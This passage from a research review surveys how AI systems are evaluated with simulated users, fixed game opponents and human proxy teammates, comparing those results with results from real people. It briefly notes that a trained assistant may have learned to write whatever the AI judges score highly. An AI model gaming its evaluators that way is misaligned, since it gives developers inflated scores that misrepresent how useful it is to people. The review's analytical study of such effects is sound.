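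*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) draws 7,275 user profiles from a large collection of ordinary chatbot use. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions. One instruction is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with examples from the person's messages to show how strong the habit should be. Without such examples, a simulator can exaggerate an instruction, and some simulated customers who were supposed to be upset even wrote stage directions such as "sniffling".

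In 600 conversations, GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. The match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. For language and spelling it rose from 6.2% to only 26.2%, so the simulators still had trouble reproducing the flaws in real users' writing. In 530 of the 600 cases, the profile had drawn on the test conversation. The researchers removed quotations that came from that conversation but kept the instructions, so most of the results don't come from entirely new material.

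They then gave random profiles to the simulated customers in tau-bench. Averaged over six simulators, the agent's success rate fell from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on shop tasks. The effect depended heavily on which model played the customer, ranging on shop tasks from a drop of 15.5 points to a gain of 5.7. Since the study had no human customers, it doesn't show which of these changes brought the score closer to the agent's success rate with real people. Someone who writes "hmm" when asking a chatbot for help with an essay may also write quite differently when an airline has lost their booking.

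Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, went further and trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, who chatted with fictional characters for their own enjoyment and rated their satisfaction along the way. Each volunteer supplied about 1,000 messages. In sessions not used for training, an AI judge mistook the simulator's message for the volunteer's in 56% of comparisons, where 50% would be ideal. For models given only a written prompt or profile, the figure was 18% to 24%. The researchers also created a scoring guide for each volunteer from that person's ratings. On average, these guides reproduced the order of the volunteers' satisfaction ratings better than a general guide did. These results show that the approach can work for new sessions with the same person, though five people are too few to represent a user population.

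Predicting what one person will choose is much harder. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant, Rufus, and then created a simulated "digital twin" of each. The twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The 0.9 may be less impressive than it sounds, because F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting that someone won't buy. A twin that always bought something would score 0.9 if people bought in 82% of cases.

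### Can a simulated user react to a new system?

Developers usually want to test a system that no real user has tried. A simulator trained on conversations with last year's assistant has to react sensibly to this year's, which may make different mistakes.

Google's *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) tests this directly, using more than 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes as if they intended to buy. Without telling them, the researchers sent some participants to a helpful assistant and others to one designed to misunderstand requests and return poor search results. They then trained a simulated user only on conversations with the helpful assistant and had it talk to the bad one, a test they call a counterfactual check.

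The trained simulator became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had, and so did an untrained model that received examples of similar human conversations at each turn. This is encouraging because their human examples didn't contain the behaviour they were reacting to. A simulator with only written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. However, a separate program could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations, partly by their flawless grammar. Meshi and Goldman leave open how realistic a simulator must be before an assistant trained with it does well with real customers.

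A simulated user can also pass for a real one but fail to step in where the real one did. *SWE-Together* (2026) built a simulated user from each recording of a programmer working with an AI coding agent, using a list of the programmer's later messages and rules for when to send them. Annotators couldn't reliably tell the difference, taking the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements. But when *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tried the same design with new agents, 96% of the sessions contained at least one point where the real programmer had stepped in and the simulated one let the agent continue. The script had no suitable message for work that the original agent had never done.

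SWE-WhatIf instead reconstructs what the programmer wanted. A language model reads the recording and lists each goal, the standards for accepting the work, and the circumstances that led the programmer to raise or drop the goal. For example, if the programmer objected that the original agent changed code too early, the simulated programmer should object only if the new agent does the same.

Kim and colleagues used 89 sessions in which people were doing their own work. Their simulator's replies were slightly more similar to the real ones than those of SWE-Together's simulator, scoring 53.2 and 51.3 respectively on a 100-point scale. The difference was larger when the simulators had to write three replies in a row (44.9 and 40.4).

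To test how simulated users react, the researchers ran each session with one agent that repeated the actions the programmer had objected to and another that avoided them. A good simulated user should get more work done with fewer messages when the agent avoids those actions. With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided them did better in 66.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. With SWE-Together, the figure was 55.6%, which was not statistically significant. No programmer came back to work with the two agents, so the test compares simulated users with a plausible expectation, not with observed human reactions.

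Some evidence also comes from real users. SWE-WhatIf's ranking of five coding models agreed with Agent Arena, a ranking based on people's own coding sessions, on the order of nine of the ten pairs. SWE-Together's ranking agreed on eight, only one fewer. In another test, 16 programmers supplied their own recordings and judged replies from simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. One weakness of SWE-WhatIf is that about half of its simulated sessions included a request for extra work that the programmer had never made.

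### Assistants trained with simulated users

Developers increasingly use simulated users to train assistants as well as test them. The assistant talks to the simulator many times, AI judges score the conversations, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the simulator behaves unlike a person, the assistant may learn habits that work only with the simulator.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users. One was an ordinary model playing the user, and another was that same model fine-tuned on real users' messages, much like UserLM. They then recruited 283 paid participants to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic that suited them. In each of at least five turns, participants saw two assistants'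 replies side by side and chose the better one.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people noticed no benefit from the training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model. These gains are moderate, but they were measured with new people and show that a more human-like simulator can lead to a better assistant.

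Suh and colleagues also tried giving the role-playing simulator personalities such as "impatient". On an automated benchmark built from real users' requests, an assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Adding personalities raised this to 61%, still below the 68% for the fine-tuned simulator. A larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75%, while larger role-playing models brought no significant improvement. The advantage was greatest for open-ended work such as creative writing and not significant for maths and programming, where the answer depends less on understanding what the user wants.

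The study also tested the assistants with simulators that they hadn't trained with. The AI judges' scores, from 0 to 100, show what an evaluator would have concluded from each simulator:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations, for testing only | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

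People preferred one of the two trained assistants. The role-playing simulator showed almost no difference between them, but both simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages put the preferred assistant clearly ahead, so they were more useful for choosing between these two.

The fine-tuned simulators were less reliable for telling whether training with the role-playing user had helped at all. With both simulators, the assistant trained that way scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no difference. The AI judges may be responsible, because the same ones scored the conversations in training and in this test, and the assistant could have learned to write what they score highly. A more realistic simulated user wouldn't correct that error.

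## Do results against fixed strategies in games hold against people and adaptive AI opponents?

AI judges can reward habits that people don't care about. Economic games avoid this problem because the players' moves alone determine the score. They also let an evaluator keep the rules the same and change only the partner, from a bot with a fixed strategy to another model or a person.

### Three games

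In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to the other, who cannot respond. Replacing the recipient with a line of text can therefore change a model's choice only through what the model believes about the recipient.

In the trust game, the partner responds only once. The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first player sends everything and gets half of the tripled sum back, both end up with $15, but the second player could also keep all $30.

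Suppose one model always keeps everything and another always returns half. In a single game with a partner who sends $10, the first model earns $30 and the second $15. Over five rounds with a bot that sends $10 every time, they earn $150 and $75. But a person would probably stop sending money to the first model after one round, leaving it with $30, while the second could still earn $75. The first model therefore scores higher in both the single game and the rounds with the bot, even though the second would probably earn more over repeated rounds with a person.

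In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs, with the model's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Model defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, yet two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. Repeating the game lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

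Suppose model A plays tit-for-tat and model B always cooperates. Over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat bot, both earn 30 points. The bot never defects first, so the test never shows that A would retaliate against a defection and B would not.

A partner that learns would quickly find out whether the model punishes defection. Suppose it cooperates for two rounds, defects in round 3, and cooperates in round 4 while it watches how the model responds. It then cooperates for the rest of the game if the model punished the defection, and defects if it didn't.

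| | Rounds 1–2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Rounds 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0 | 5 | 18 | 29 |
| Model B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

### What tournaments against fixed strategies show

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament between computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a similar tournament against 240 strategies that researchers have collected since then. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round.

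The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, or better. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate after a defection and forgive later. But their lead grew more slowly against strategies that adapt to the other player. Singh and colleagues suspect that such opponents can exploit patterns in the models' play.

The researchers also switched the opponent's strategy mid-game. This tests whether a model detects a change, which games against an ordinary fixed opponent cannot test. But the switch happens regardless of what the model does, so the test still doesn't show how a model performs when its own behaviour causes its partner to change.

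Ten people played against the same kinds of opponent. In the paper's results table, they took 5.4 rounds to adjust to the switch, compared with 3.7 for the best model, but the introduction describes the models as slower than people. The table also shows models cooperating slightly more than people after the switch, while the text reports the opposite.

The payoffs are also puzzling. A player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can earn at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points per round, but the table gives 4.25 for models with that cooperation rate. These inconsistencies, and the sample of only ten people, make the human comparison hard to use. The same people also played against the best model, but the table omits the model's results, which an evaluator would need to judge whether its performance against fixed strategies holds against people.

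A much larger comparison shows how the choice of opponents can affect a ranking. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in the ten cooperation games, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time.

These two models didn't face the same partners. Nine of the more capable models, including Opus, played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16, including Nano, also played against one another. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected, which gives a rough idea of how much the partner matters:

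cooperation rate ≈ r · c + f · (1 − c),

where c is the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates, r is how often the model cooperates after that, and f is how often it cooperates after a defection. For Opus, r is 92.8% and f is 4.5%. With a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds. With one who cooperates 30% of the time, it would do so in 31%, and with one who always defects, in 4.5%.

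For Nano, the two rates are 2.1% and 1.0%, so it would rarely cooperate with any partner. Opus is more cooperative when its partner cooperates, but the 70-point gap would almost disappear if both models played against a constant defector. The calculation also assumes that r and f stay the same with a new partner, which can't be confirmed by testing against fixed opponents.

The choice of partners could explain more of the differences between models from the same company. Affonso suggests that cooperation may increase with capability at Anthropic, because two small Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and four larger models about 70%. But the Haiku models also faced other language models, some of which rarely cooperated, while the larger ones faced only fixed strategies. The fall in cooperation from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano is more convincing because both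 were in the group that also played against other models.

The study also covers trust games, where its trust index runs from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a single index doesn't show whether a model treats a stranger differently from a partner it will meet again. In the earlier experiments that Affonso cites, people sent about half of their money and returned about 37% of the tripled amount. At that rate, a person who sent $5 to a stranger would get back about $5.55, a gain of only 55 cents.

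### Winning without understanding the opponent

A high score against a fixed opponent can come from learning its rule or from opponent modelling, a more general ability to work out what an opponent will do. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated the two with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite.

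One opponent repeated its last choice after a win and switched after a loss, so its next move followed directly from the previous round. Another was a program that estimates how the other player is learning about it. The third was GPT-5.4. A model that the researchers had trained by rewarding good play got these results:

| Opponent | Rounds won as seeker | Rounds won as hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | 88.3% | 83.4% |
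| Estimates how the other player learns | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 32.5% |

A player who chose at random would win half of the rounds on average against any of these opponents. The trained model did worse than that against GPT-5.4, which suggests that GPT-5.4 could partly predict its moves. The model's success against the simple rule didn't carry over. However, the researchers had no matching results from before the training, so this doesn't show that the training made the model worse against this opponent.

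Xie and colleagues knew the exact probability of each programmed opponent's next move, so they could also check the models' predictions directly. Another trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, played better after training, but its predictions on six recorded games were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. This can happen because the best move depends only on which of the opponent's moves is more likely. A model that estimates 95% when the true figure is 55% still chooses the best move, but it does so from a poor estimate and may fail when the opponent changes.

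GPT-5.4 instead had trouble working out from the opponent's moves what the opponent believed. When the researchers told it what the opponent believed about its next move, it chose the best action in 96.3% of cases, up from 66.7% when it had to rely on its own estimate. All of these results come from one very simple game without human players.

### When the partner changes

One finding from a fixed opponent did hold with people. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a coordination game known as the Battle of the Sexes. The players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each has a different favourite, which brings that player 10 points and the other 7. People often solve this by taking turns. (Games in which both players want exactly the same thing are the subject of the next section.)

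When a bot alternated between the two players' preferred options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so their choices matched in only half of the rounds. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the bot's moves, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. They therefore told it to predict the bot's move before choosing its own. It then matched the bot in 80% of rounds as the first player, but in only 30% as the second player, down from 50%. Results against the bot alone did not show clearly whether the instruction helped.

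Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 paid participants to play against GPT-4 with or without the instruction. GPT-4 and the participants chose the same option significantly more often with the instruction, and the participants earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction slightly increased joint cooperation but had no significant effect on the participants' scores. The improvement seen with the bot when GPT-4 went first therefore also appeared with people, at least in direction.

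GPT-4's most striking behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma was that it never cooperated again with a bot that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. The experiment with people did not directly test this behaviour. A person might give up on GPT-4 or try to persuade it to cooperate again, but the bot could do neither. The test with the bot therefore shows how GPT-4 reacts to a defection, but not how much that reaction would damage a relationship with a person.

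A one-shot game could not have revealed this habit because it has no later round in which to forgive. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games. In one of them, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The model was also fairer than people in the dictator game. The human figures came from earlier experiments, so they show how generous the model was by human standards, but not what would happen if it played with a person.

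Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of changing partners in *GLEE*, a collection of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion games. In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which usually loses value each round. The researchers had 13 models play about 80,000 games in every pairing, including with copies of themselves.

No model was best against every partner. As the first player in bargaining, Mistral Large ranked 11th of 13 on average, but it was the best choice against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that earned the most as the second player. Even when the test partner is a reactive AI, a model's rank may therefore be a poor guide to how it would rank with a different partner.

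Shapira and colleagues also recruited 3,405 people, who earned a small bonus based on their results. People's results were more extreme than the models'. In bargaining, people gained 6.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash did as the first player, but 17.1 points less than it did as the second. They did better than every model in persuasion and worse than every model in price negotiation.

All these people played against Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the study can't show whether the other 12 models would keep their ranking with human partners, which is the comparison a developer would need most. The human scores are also harder to compare with the models' scores, because the models played with many partners. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but an average adjustment can't fully correct for partners that suit some players better than others.

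The correlation between the first offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63 when the model made that offer to a person, but only 0.18 when a person made it to the model. Shapira and colleagues attribute this difference to anchoring, the tendency to let the first number influence later judgements. If they are right, a test against another model would underestimate how much an AI negotiator can gain from people by opening with a greedy offer.

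### Does it matter whom the model thinks it is playing?

A model's behaviour may depend on what it believes about its partner as well as on what the partner does. Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 two different descriptions of the bot that defected once, without changing the bot's strategy. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again. When they told it that the bot would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

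Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, instead varied what they told models about their partner's identity. In their game, two models each received 10 points per round for 20 rounds and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a model got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, and its partner also got 0.8. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a copy of itself. The claim that it was playing a copy was untrue in the first two studies.

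The researchers also told some models to put the common good first and others to maximise their own points. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the partner was supposedly a copy and both models had the same goal. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round, and didn't ask the models to explain their reasoning.

| Model | Common good, first study | Common good, second study | Own points, first study | Own points, second study |
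|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models contributed less to a supposed copy when they were meant to serve the common good and more when they were meant to be selfish. Long and Teplica describe the effect in the second study as slightly less pronounced, but for these pairings most of it disappeared, and some of the differences changed direction. The repeated reminders may partly explain this. Claude sometimes commented on them, once noting that it had received the seventh.

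Most of the figures also combine the label's direct effect with the models' reactions to each other. Both models received the new label, so a small change in one model's first contribution could alter the rest of the game. Only the first round isolates the label's effect, because neither model has seen the other move. In that round, the gap was already 2 to 3 points for every model except Llama in the first study, and some significant differences remained in the second study.

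In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it had instructions to serve the common good and knew that the others were copies, the opposite of its reaction in the first two studies. A label can change a model's behaviour, but the effect depends so much on the wording and the size of the group that an evaluator couldn't predict it for a new test. In *GLEE*, where the instructions called the players Alice and Bob, pairing a model with a copy of itself did not make the results fairer or more efficient.

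None of these experiments compared how a model plays when told its partner is a person with how it plays when told its partner is an AI. Long and Teplica suggest this as future work. A fixed opponent would help, because if the evaluator sets all of the partner's moves in advance and changes only "a person" to "an AI agent", any consistent difference in the model's play must come from the label. Such a test would show whether results from games between AI agents underestimate or overestimate how well a model treats people.

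### How people treat an AI partner

People also play differently when they know that their partner is an AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) summarises experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that the other player was GPT. A simulated partner based on records of people playing one another may therefore be friendlier than the people a model would meet if it has to identify itself as an AI.

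The label doesn't always have this effect. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) added a bot to each group of three paid participants. Some groups were told that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a person. The bot always contributed everything to a shared pool, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

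The label made no detectable difference among the 236 participants in the final sample. The researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 5 of the 100 tokens each player received per round. Participants also cooperated about equally often in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards, regardless of the label.

But participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had done. Whether the fourth player, a bot, gave everything or nothing had little effect on how much they gave, so its label was unlikely to have much effect either. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can see individual contributions. It may not apply to a person negotiating with a single AI agent, who knows which offers the agent made.

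People in these games often can't talk to their partner, which removes another influence on cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes communication as one of the strongest aids to cooperation between people, but says it is almost entirely untested in strategic games between people and AI. In *GLEE*'s games between models, free-text messages made bargaining fairer and more efficient but had the opposite effect in persuasion. Results from games without communication may therefore change in either direction once the players can talk.

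### Choices stated in advance

Experimental economists have a version of the one-way test called the strategy method. In a live trust game, the second player sees how much money has arrived and then decides what to return. With the strategy method, the second player states in advance what they would return for every possible amount, and the experimenter applies the answer that matches the first player's choice. If the first player can send whole dollars up to $10, the second player gives ten answers. The method also shows what people would do in rare situations, such as when someone sends only $1.

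In 2011, the economists Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed experiments that compared choices people stated in advance with choices they made in live play. Most of the experiments found no difference. Whenever an experimental change affected choices stated in advance, it also affected choices in live play. However, people punished others less when they decided in advance, perhaps because an imagined insult makes them less angry than a real one. For short games, this is a good argument for using one-way tests to find the direction of an effect, but a weaker one for using them to measure how strongly people retaliate.

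Longer games make the method impractical. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so a complete plan for ten rounds has to cover

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 situations.

An evaluator could instead ask a model only for its first move and its response to each of the four possible results of the previous round. These five answers would fully describe tit-for-tat, but not behaviour that depends on how many rounds remain. In Affonso's study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth.

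A similar shortcut for AI models is to show them a recorded game and ask what comes next. Xie and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to predict opponents. When they left the description of the opponent out of half of the training examples, the model's prediction error fell by 32% in tests where it had to rely on the opponent's moves alone. They haven't yet tested whether this model would also earn more in live play, where better predictions would change its moves and a learning opponent would respond to those moves.

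## Do AI agents that work well with stand-in teammates also work well with people and other agents?

Teammates who share one score have no reason to exploit each other, unlike the partners in many of the games in the previous section. But two competent agents can still work badly together, because many tasks have several equally good solutions and teammates have to choose the same one.

### Why a shared goal isn't enough

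Suppose two agents meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to its own left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass and both score a point. Otherwise they collide and score nothing. Agent A learned by practising with copies of itself and always steps left. Agent B learned the same way, but its copies happened to settle on the right.

| Partner | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | Score of an agent that chooses at random |
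|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Agent B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| People who step left 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 50% |

A and B each follow a convention, an arbitrary solution that works only if both partners use it. Testing an agent with copies of itself (self-play) can't reveal this problem because the copies share its convention, but testing it with agents it didn't train with (cross-play) can. Self-play would also rank the random agent last, although that agent does better than B with these people.

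People also learn, unlike most stand-in teammates. Someone who steps right at first and then copies A's last move would collide with A only in the first of ten meetings, so A would score 90%. A behaves the same way with every partner, but it scores 100% with its copies, 0% with B and 90% with this person.

### Overcooked and the first tests with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why success in competitive games did little to reveal this problem. An agent that plans for perfect play usually gains when its opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, it gets 7 points instead of the 3 it planned for. When the players share a score, a mistake hurts them both. In the matching example, the agent makes a move that would earn 8 points if the person also played perfectly, but the person makes a mistake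 and the pair gets 1.

The test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. They repeat this as often as they can in the time allowed. The test used five kitchens, including a narrow ring where the cooks block each other if they walk in opposite directions, and one where neither cook can make soup alone.

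Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained with copies of itself, one with a population of similar agents, and one with a program that imitated people. The agent trained with the imitation program scored significantly higher on average than the other two. It scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

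The researchers saw behaviour that may explain this. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way.

Records of human play are expensive to collect, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from more varied AI partners. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play, so that the agents could develop different conventions, and saved a beginner, an average and an expert version of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

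Before involving people, the researchers tested the agent with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: an imitation of human players, other self-play agents, and untrained agents. It did better with each kind than agents trained by three older methods. The range of skill among its training partners mattered a lot. When the researchers trained an agent only with the expert versions of those partners, its team's average with the imitation of human players fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7.

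Then 114 paid online participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. The new agent's teams again served the most soup, and leaving the less skilled partners out of its training again made it significantly worse. The tests with artificial partners had correctly predicted the best method and the direction of this effect, but they couldn't predict everything that people cared about. Two of the older methods led to similar numbers of soups, but participants clearly preferred the agent trained with an imitation of people.

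Partners who all want the highest score can still be too alike. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, but the person dislikes onions and cooks with tomatoes. An agent trained only with efficient partners has never encountered a partner like this, so it spoils the tomato soup. Training with another 100 efficient partners wouldn't prevent this, and testing with them wouldn't reveal it.

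### How well do imitations of people predict results with people?

The imitations in these studies are human proxy models, programs trained on recorded games to predict what a person would do next. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs on 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the games to build the training partner and the other half to build the test partner, so that no agent was tested with the same partner it had trained with. The proxies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

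The self-play agents were at a larger disadvantage with these proxies than with people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the proxies couldn't do. A proxy that never adapts may therefore exaggerate the harm from a rigid convention, as in the corridor.

A rigid habit can help an agent work with people. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a study with 130 participants from a Chinese university, one agent did well with people because it always went around the kitchen counterclockwise, which made it easy to adapt to. Participants still preferred the researchers' own agent. People can also change roles as they play. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), they gradually took over more of the serving from their AI partner, although the team's score stayed about the same. A stand-in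 teammate built from games between two people might never make this change.

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) collected published Overcooked scores for several training methods, including the one from Strouse and colleagues, which is listed as FCP.

| Method | Score with a human proxy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 157 | 119 |
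| HiPT | 134 | 131 |
| PECAN | 105 | 134 |
| MEP | 98 | 98 |
| TrajeDi | 76 | 87 |

The proxy puts seven of the ten pairs of methods in the same order as people do. It ranks the same two methods lowest but reverses the order of the top three. The scores come from separate papers with different participants, so those differences, rather than the proxies, may explain some of the disagreement.

Studies that test all the agents with the same people are more encouraging. *CooT* (2025) introduced an agent that adapts to its partner during play. It outperformed three other agents both with artificial partners and with 36 people, half of whom chose it as their favourite. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested its method with other agents, then human proxies, then 73 people, and reports that it coordinated better than earlier methods. But people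 played in only two of the five kitchens. Each paper also introduced the method that performed best, and a method that did well with proxies but failed with people would be less likely to be published.

### Hanabi, where people disliked a partner that scored just as well

Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, but players of the card game Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to build five piles, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints about the colour or number of a partner's cards. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning, and agents can develop a private code. Some agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which a human partner would not guess.

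Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the scores that earlier studies had reported for Hanabi agents. Three agents had results with all three kinds of partner:

| Agent | With its own copies | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (follows written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| SAD+AUX (learned through self-play) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
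| Other-Play (learned to avoid private codes) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

SAD+AUX scored almost twice as much as Intentional AI when paired with copies of itself, but much less when paired with people. The studies used different sets of partners, so small differences between the scores mean little. An agent can also score well with "other AI agents" because they are nearly the same as it, since agents trained separately with the same method may still share many habits.

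Siu and colleagues then had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, which follows rules based on common human conventions. Scores did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and thought it was the better player. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Even the three people who reached 24 points with Other-Play gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play.

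*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, tested whether games between AI agents could predict such opinions. In the study, 241 people each played with two of eight agents and rated them as teammates. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the agents' average scores with unrelated AI agents correlated at only 0.05 with people's ratings. The two agents that scored highest with unrelated AI agents were rated poorly. Even the agents' scores with people correlated at only 0.20 with the ratings.

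These correlations partly reflect disagreement between participants. Each agent has only one average score with other AI agents, so this score can't explain why two people rate the same agent differently. The analysis also covers only seven agents, however many people rate them. It is strong evidence against using cross-play scores to predict how much people will like an agent, but it doesn't show that they fail to predict how many points the agent will earn with people.

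People gave some of their highest ratings to agents that had learned the game by themselves. These agents were trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private codes by teaching an agent to rely on what the cards and hints literally show.

The partner's skill matters as well. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), strangers played online with two AI agents or with human experts, without knowing which was which. Both agents, trained on human games, scored higher overall than the experts. The agents tended to do better than the experts with less experienced partners, but the experts did better with expert partners. Each group played few games, so this pattern is uncertain. If it holds, whether the agents or the experts appear to be better teammates depends on the skill of the partners used in the test.

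### A shared set of human proxies

Researchers have often built their own proxies, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore created four Hanabi proxies that anyone can use online but not download. Developers register a test in advance and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies, so they can't keep adjusting the agent until it suits these particular partners.

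The proxies learned from more than 147,000 games on a Hanabi website. Pure imitation wasn't enough, because one mistake could lead to a situation that the recorded players had never faced. In three-player games between imitators, about 71% ended with zero points. The researchers therefore let the imitators practise with copies of themselves, but penalised them for moving away from human play. Training minimises

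(1 − λ) · L + λ · D,

where L is lower when the proxy plays better, D measures how far its choices have moved from the original imitator's, and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0 the proxy could invent its own code, and with λ = 1 it would remain a fragile imitator. After this training, only 0.27% of the three-player games ended with zero points.

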